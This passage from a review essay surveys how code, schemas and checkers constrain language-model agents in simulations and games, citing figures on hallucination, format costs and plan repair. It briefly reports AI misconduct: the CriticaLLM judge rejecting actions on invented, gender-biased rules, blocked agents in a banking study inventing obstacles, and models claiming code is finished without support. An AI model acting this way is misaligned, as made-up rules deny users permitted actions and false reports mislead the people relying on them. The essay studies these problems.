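The two simpler methods make a better comparison because they differ only in whether the model saw the earlier documents. When it did, entity agreement between documents rose from 0.647 to 0.850, but fidelity to the brief barely changed, from 0.532 to 0.540.

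Flynt calls this consistent hallucination. If the first document gives an invented cause for an outage, the model reads that cause as background when it writes the next document, and the ticket, the chat and the final report all end up with the same false explanation. The averages fit this account but don't prove it, since Flynt did not track individual inventions from one document to the next. The model might also have copied true names from earlier documents into later ones while omitting the same facts.

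The mechanism is still plausible. Hoang's flight assistant repeated its own earlier errors, and the agents in the study of false beliefs kept accepting claims that remained in memory and shared text. In a simulated town, three characters may all remember dinner at the new bistro because of a single invented sentence. A researcher comparing their accounts would find that they agree perfectly, and would have to check the event log to discover that the bistro doesn't exist.

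### What code leaves to the model

Flynt writes that language models fill in none of the fields in OrgForge's event records and that no change of state depends on their prose. In other parts of the design, however, model output affects what happens. When a model reports that the code for a ticket is complete, the program opens a request to merge it, and a model playing the reviewer decides whether the merge goes ahead. After a customer replies, another model judges how far the sale has progressed. The program also measures the tone of chat messages and adjusts an employee's stress by up to five points.

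Some of these are legitimate choices, such as where a character eats or whether a reviewer approves something. But whether a piece of code is finished is a question of fact, and the engine has nothing to check the answer against. If the model answers yes, the program treats an unsupported claim as true and acts on it. Flynt partly allows for this by dividing the output into three levels. The first, which is the only one that serves as an answer key, contains departures, outages and other events that code determines, and these are the same in every run with the same settings. Daily activities depend partly on the planners, and the wording of documents varies freely.

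Code can also keep a faulty record even when no model invents anything during the run. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a language model designs practice environments. A database holds each environment's state, and its constraints restrict every change, but some environments update the state incompletely. For example, a shop might take a customer's money without reducing its stock. Every later sale of the missing item would then pass the validator.

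Dialogue remains the hardest part to control. *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026) is unusual in counting inventions in dialogue with and without a change to the design. The game's author fixes the facts of a case, and the player questions suspects voiced by a language model. The paper counts a response as a critical hallucination if it breaks the authored story, for instance by sending the player after a person or clue that doesn't exist. The count also includes some technical failures that ruin the scene.

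When the language model worked alone, 17.80% of responses contained at least one critical hallucination. In the other version, a second model read the player's question and picked the most relevant clue from the author's tree of facts, and the program added that clue to the prompt. The rate fell to 6.27%, so some responses still misled the player or broke the game even though the author's facts never changed. As in OrgForge, the improvement came from choosing the right facts for each prompt rather than from rejecting false sentences afterwards.

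Rejecting invented details would require checking the text itself. Huang and colleagues, whose validator doesn't check the narration, suggest either recording more details in the state or adding a separate program to check the text. A solver like LELMA's could test the claims that a model manages to translate into logic. Where a character only has to report a record, such as a menu or a timetable, the program can display it directly, as Hoang's did with the flights. But the model has to write a suspect's account of Tuesday evening, and any sentence in it could mention a witness who doesn't exist.

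## What constraints cost in usefulness

A constraint can stop agents from inventing facts and still make a simulation less useful. How to measure usefulness depends on the simulation's purpose. If agents have to complete tasks, usefulness depends on how many they complete correctly and how much time and money this takes. If people play in the simulated world, it depends on whether they find the world interesting and whether their choices make a difference. If researchers want to draw conclusions about people, the results have to come from the social process under study, not from how they set up the software.

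### Reasoning inside a format

In the extraction studies, enforcing a schema hardly changed the accuracy of copied values. Constraints may affect reasoning more, because models often solve problems by writing out the steps. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues restricted models' answers to JSON, XML or YAML, three formats for structured text. The models reasoned worse than when they answered in free text, and stricter formats caused larger losses. Later that year dottxt, which makes constrained-decoding software, replied that the comparison between constrained and unconstrained answers was unfair.

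*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of requesting a format and enforcing it separately, testing ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and open-ended writing. Most open-weight models did worse when the prompt asked for a structured answer, whether or not software enforced the structure, so the loss came mainly from the request. Writing quality also fell, which matters for the dialogue in simulations. Recent commercial models showed almost no loss.

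*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) argues that those models seemed immune only because the tests were too easy for them. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 5.3 percentage points lower on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, when it had to structure its reasoning. Choosing a restaurant is much easier than AIME, so a strong model would probably lose little in a simulated town.

### Small models and the three-hour meeting

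Many simulations use small models, which have less spare capacity. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems each, such as working out who holds a key after two swaps. In one condition the prompt asked for JSON, and in the other, software enforced a schema that allowed only the answer.

| | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
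| Output matches the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answer, in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answer that a program could use | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid output with a wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The practical loss was smaller than the 8.7-point drop in correct answers, because many of those answers came in a form no program could read. Usable answers fell by only one point on average, but the change varied widely between models. Usable answers fell by 6.1 and 12.6 points for two Qwen2.5 models, while the averages imply a rise of about 16 points for SmolLM2, which often broke the format when nothing enforced it.

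The last row of the table is more worrying for a simulation, because a program that checks only the format would accept all of these wrong answers.

Ray's most striking result comes from a calendar task. A 1.5-billion-parameter model turned 200 meeting requests into JSON objects with a date, time, length, guest and topic. Every output was valid whether the prompt merely asked for this format or the format was enforced, but enforcing it cut the share of correct outputs from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were in the meeting's length, such as a 30-minute meeting recorded as 180 minutes.

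One possible cause of this loss, as with the losses in *STAGE*, is a grammar that blocked the model's usual spacing or field order. Ray did not test this, so other schemas may not cause as large a loss. A lack of room to reason doesn't obviously explain the loss, since the model had to write the same object both times. Developers can look for such losses by checking a sample of values with enforcement on and off.

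### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

Nguyen and colleagues varied where the model reasoned and whether software enforced the format. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names. They either wrote their reasoning in a JSON field before the answer, or reasoned in ordinary text and then put only the answer in JSON. When software enforced the format, it also required the answer to be exactly four letters. The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the models.

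| Model | Reasoning inside JSON, not enforced | Reasoning inside JSON, enforced | Reasoning first, not enforced | Reasoning first, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0% | 2.0% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 9.8% | 54.2% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 79.6% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1% | 88.9% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 95.7% |

Enforcement helped every model in the table, whether it reasoned inside or outside the JSON. But even with enforcement, Llama3-8B scored 69 points lower when it reasoned inside the JSON. The largest model scored only 2.4 points lower, and Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher.

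Some of the gains from enforcement came from making outputs readable. When the models reasoned first, most of the gain came from requiring a four-letter answer. For the names Camilo, Becky, Eliza and Rebecca, one model correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". With the rule enforced, it could not stop after three letters and wrote "oyaa". The rule helped because it contained true information about the answer, as a closed list rebuilt from the world state does.

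The findings of Ray and Nguyen and colleagues are mostly compatible. Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking does no harm if the reasoning stays the same, and their models could reason in every condition. Ray's enforced schema left no room for reasoning. On two-step arithmetic, only a third of the outputs matched the schema when the prompt just asked for JSON, probably in part because the models wrote out their working. When the schema was enforced, correct answers fell from 32.2% to 5.3%.

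In a smaller test with four models, Ray let the models solve each problem before software formatted the answer. The answers were usable 40.7% of the time, compared with 26.8% under the answer-only schema. Most of the loss on reasoning tasks is therefore avoidable.

The format itself can add very few tokens and little delay. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, switching from free text to JSON within one answer added fewer than 15 tokens, while using a second model to do the formatting nearly doubled token use. In Ray's calendar task, enforcement added 0.06 seconds to an average of 1.63 seconds. The reasoning uses more tokens. If eleven characters each planned once an hour, with Nguyen and colleagues' usual limit of 600 reasoning tokens per plan, a simulated day would take up to 158,400 reasoning tokens.

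Constraints can also reduce accuracy when the closed list uses different words from the prompt. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues prompted four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". Enforcing those two labels left accuracy almost unchanged, but accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points when the software allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing". A similar loss could occur in a simulated town if the prompt mentions the Local Diner but the list contains only a code number for it. Using the same names in both places avoids the problem.

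### Game masters with and without functions

In a tabletop role-playing game, the game master describes the world, plays its inhabitants and applies the rules. In *You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth* (Song, Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2024), GPT-4 played both the game master and the players in 24 scenes. In some versions, the game master could call functions that rolled dice or updated the record of the game. In one scene, a player tried to drink a "Super Speed potion", and the function blocked this because the player owned only a "Super Strength potion". Seven people rated transcripts, with higher scores being better.

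| Version | Consistency | Following the rules | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice and record functions | 4.39 | 3.95 | 3.77 |
| Dice function only | 3.98 | 3.65 | 3.40 |
| Record functions only | 3.36 | 3.27 | 3.44 |
| Record in the prompt, never updated | 3.42 | 3.36 | 2.80 |
| Record rewritten by GPT-4 | 3.70 | 3.63 | 2.94 |
| No functions and no maintained record | 3.69 | 3.86 | 3.36 |

The version with all the functions scored highest on all three measures, although its lead over the last two versions in following the rules could be due to chance. The functions did not make the stories duller. Song and colleagues suggest that the function results gave the model specific details to build on.

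Adding only some of the functions worked less well. Without a dice function, the players and the game master sometimes waited endlessly for a roll. With only the record functions, the game master kept introducing new events before the players had dealt with the earlier ones.

The last version shows that invention can have some value in a game. It sometimes added unrelated content that readers still found interesting, and it scored well above the version with a fixed record. But it scored below the version with all the functions, so players may not have to choose between a consistent world and an interesting one. The evidence is limited, since each person read only two scenes, each in six versions, and none of them played the game. The functions also did not guarantee a correct record, since the version with all of them updated the state correctly only 42.2% of the time in separate tests.

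*CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) tested a language-model game master with nine experienced players. A second language model checked every action a player typed and rejected those that broke the rules or didn't fit the story. All nine players had actions rejected. Six thought the rejections were mostly legitimate, and six said the checks helped their immersion. But six felt that their choices had little or no effect on the game, and seven found few interesting surprises.

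Nobody played a version without the judge, so the checks may not have caused these complaints. The game master saw only a summary of the plot and the last three phases of play, which would also make it hard to build on a player's earlier choices. Berlaimont and colleagues see a conflict between keeping to the planned story and adapting it to the players.

Some rejections were based on invented rules. The judge stopped a female character from exploring alone because she "is a girl", but allowed a male character to do the same. It also refused to let a player shoot an arrow at a ghost. Ordinary code would apply the same movement rule to both characters. But code can't easily judge an action that nobody foresaw, and the freedom to try such actions is much of the appeal of these games. A designer could use code for movement, money and possessions, and let the model judge the rest.

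### Plans that a program rewrites

A program can repair an impossible plan instead of rejecting it. This keeps the simulation moving, but the program then makes some of the character's decisions. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online society where characters have to eat, sleep, study, work and trade. A language model proposes a list of actions, and a program called the action simulator tests the list against the rules before the character acts. If a step fails, the simulator can add a meal or some sleep, reduce a purchase or obtain a missing material. If these simple repairs don't work, another component looks for an alternative based on the character's past successes and failures.

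Fan and colleagues compared 10,149 proposed lists from 80 agents with the versions that the simulator approved. The agents worked on four tasks.

| Task | Lists changed | Median length after repair | Proposed actions kept | Approved actions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech production while staying healthy | 97.1% | 3.13 times the original | 75.8% | 47.0% |
| Gaining wealth and education | 98.1% | 2.46 times | 70.7% | 65.8% |
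| Trying out many actions | 90.6% | 1.59 times | 77.7% | 73.7% |
| Making computer chips | 100.0% | 5.56 times | 40.3% | 36.6% |

The last column counts the actions completed before the program had to correct the list again or make a new plan. Many actions failed because the world changed after the check, for example when other characters' trades moved a price.

At the typical rates for the chip task, a list of nine actions would grow to 50, and fewer than four of the original nine would remain. The model would then have proposed only about 7% of the character's planned actions. In the task with the fewest repairs, it would have proposed about half. These estimates are rough because they combine a median with an average.

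Fan and colleagues argue that the simulator mostly preserves the intent of the model's plans. In the first task, 95.2% of the kinds of production, trade, study and work in the original lists remained. Many of the added actions were steps that a person would leave out of a plan, such as walking to the workshop. On this reading, the model sets the character's goals and the program determines how to reach them.

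Whether this is good enough depends on what the researcher measures. The added walks don't matter if the researcher is studying which careers the characters pursue. But suppose the marketing town used a similar program that sent any hungry character to the cheapest open restaurant. The Fried Chicken Shop would gain customers after its price cut even if the model had ignored the price, so the researcher would be measuring the effect of the program's rule.

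Researchers can reduce this risk by recording who chose each action and leaving the repairs out of their measurements. They can also return an impossible plan to the model with the reason it failed, so it can choose again. This takes another request, and the banking study showed that blocked agents sometimes invent obstacles. Fan and colleagues did not test a version without the simulator, so their results don't show how much the repairs improved the characters' performance.

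### Freedom and rules in models of society

Some researchers think that agents who speak freely make a simulation less useful as a scientific model. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, explain why with a thought experiment based on the Bass model, a 1969 account of how new products spread. In a version with individual agents, a person adopts the product in a given year if either of these conditions holds:

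- *x*₁ < *p*
- *x*₂ < *q* × (share of the person's contacts who have adopted)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, *p* is the influence of the media and *q* is the influence of other people. If *p* is 0.01, *q* is 0.15 and four of ten contacts have adopted, the chance of adoption is 1 − 0.99 × 0.94, or about 7%. A researcher can isolate the effect of social influence by doubling *q* and running the model again.

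Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the rule with two language-model characters, Novy, who loves gadgets, and Stony, who distrusts them. If the two talk freely, they may discuss the weather and their frustrations, and the reason for Stony's decision is hard to find in the transcript. The researcher can limit the topic and the number of turns and demand a yes or no at the end, but this moves the simulation from "modelling decisions" towards "staging decisions". If the prompt also tells Stony to decide by counting the friends who have adopted, the conversation serves no purpose and the original rule would work better.

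They conclude that language-model agents are better suited to studying language and meaning than to studying how large-scale patterns emerge. This is a strong argument against using conversation where a simple rule would do. It doesn't show that every constraint removes the behaviour worth studying, because a constraint can check facts without prescribing choices. In one of their examples, Novy tells Stony, "And you also saw how amazing it was!", although Stony has no such memory. A check against the event log could catch this fabrication and still let Stony decide whether to buy the product.

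Fixed rules can also produce a finding by themselves. In AIvilization, characters with more education tended to be richer, with a rank correlation of 0.648 among 11,856 employed characters. But the platform's rules reserve the better-paid jobs for educated characters. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they designed this link, and the only finding they claim is how characters sorted themselves into groups.

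Removing the rules wouldn't necessarily restore human variety. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that language models tend to act like an "average persona". In one number-choosing task, GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as people (33, 50 and 66) but picked less popular numbers much more rarely than people did. Of the 21 simulation studies they reviewed, fewer than half measured how much the agents' behaviour varied, and most of those found less variety than among people. Wu and colleagues warn that too many possible actions can lead to invalid behaviour, but also that a simulation framework can introduce too many of the researcher's assumptions.

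### Whether a schema can change the result

Even a schema that permits every choice might influence which one the model makes. The best evidence for this comes from changes to the input. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They gave each agent the same strategic personality, aimed at maximising its own payoff, but wrote the description as plain prose, a bullet list or a table. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, those with the bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those with the prose.

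The format also mattered against an opponent that always cooperated. Agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than those with the prose. Against this opponent, cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so 2.00 is the largest gap possible. The agents with the table must have defected almost every round and those with the prose almost never.

A follow-up paper, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), compared four models. The table gives the largest change in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of rewriting caused when two agents played each other.

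| Model | Format of the personality | Wording of the game | Format of past moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |

The format of the personality had by far the largest effect for three of the models. Gemini's two smaller figures could be due to chance, as could Claude's and DeepSeek's figures for past moves. Interaction between agents can also magnify a difference. Switching from prose to a bullet list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against opponents with fixed strategies, but by 75.2 points when both players were language models. Interaction reduced the effect for DeepSeek.

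A second experiment simulated 100 users of a social network. When their personalities were rewritten from bullet points to prose, GPT-5.2's agents took the same type of action 99.7% of the time, so counting only posts, replies and reposts would have shown almost no change. But they chose the same person to reply to or repost only 55.1% of the time, and they interacted more with people who held different opinions.

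None of these experiments varied the output schema, so they don't show that a schema has effects of this size. This is still worth testing, because field names can act as instructions and list order can influence an agent's choice. Logic checks can also influence choices, as LELMA's corrections did when GPT-4o played the same game.

A researcher can test for such effects by running the same simulation with several schemas that permit the same choices but differ in field names, order and layout. If the Fried Chicken Shop gains customers under all of them, the schema probably didn't cause the gain. A gain that appears only when the shop is listed first is weak evidence about the effect of prices. Ye and colleagues recommend repeating such tests with several models before making claims about language-model agents in general. Testing four schemas on three models, with 30 runs of each combination,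 would take 360 simulations, although a researcher who only wants ideas for further study could reasonably run fewer.
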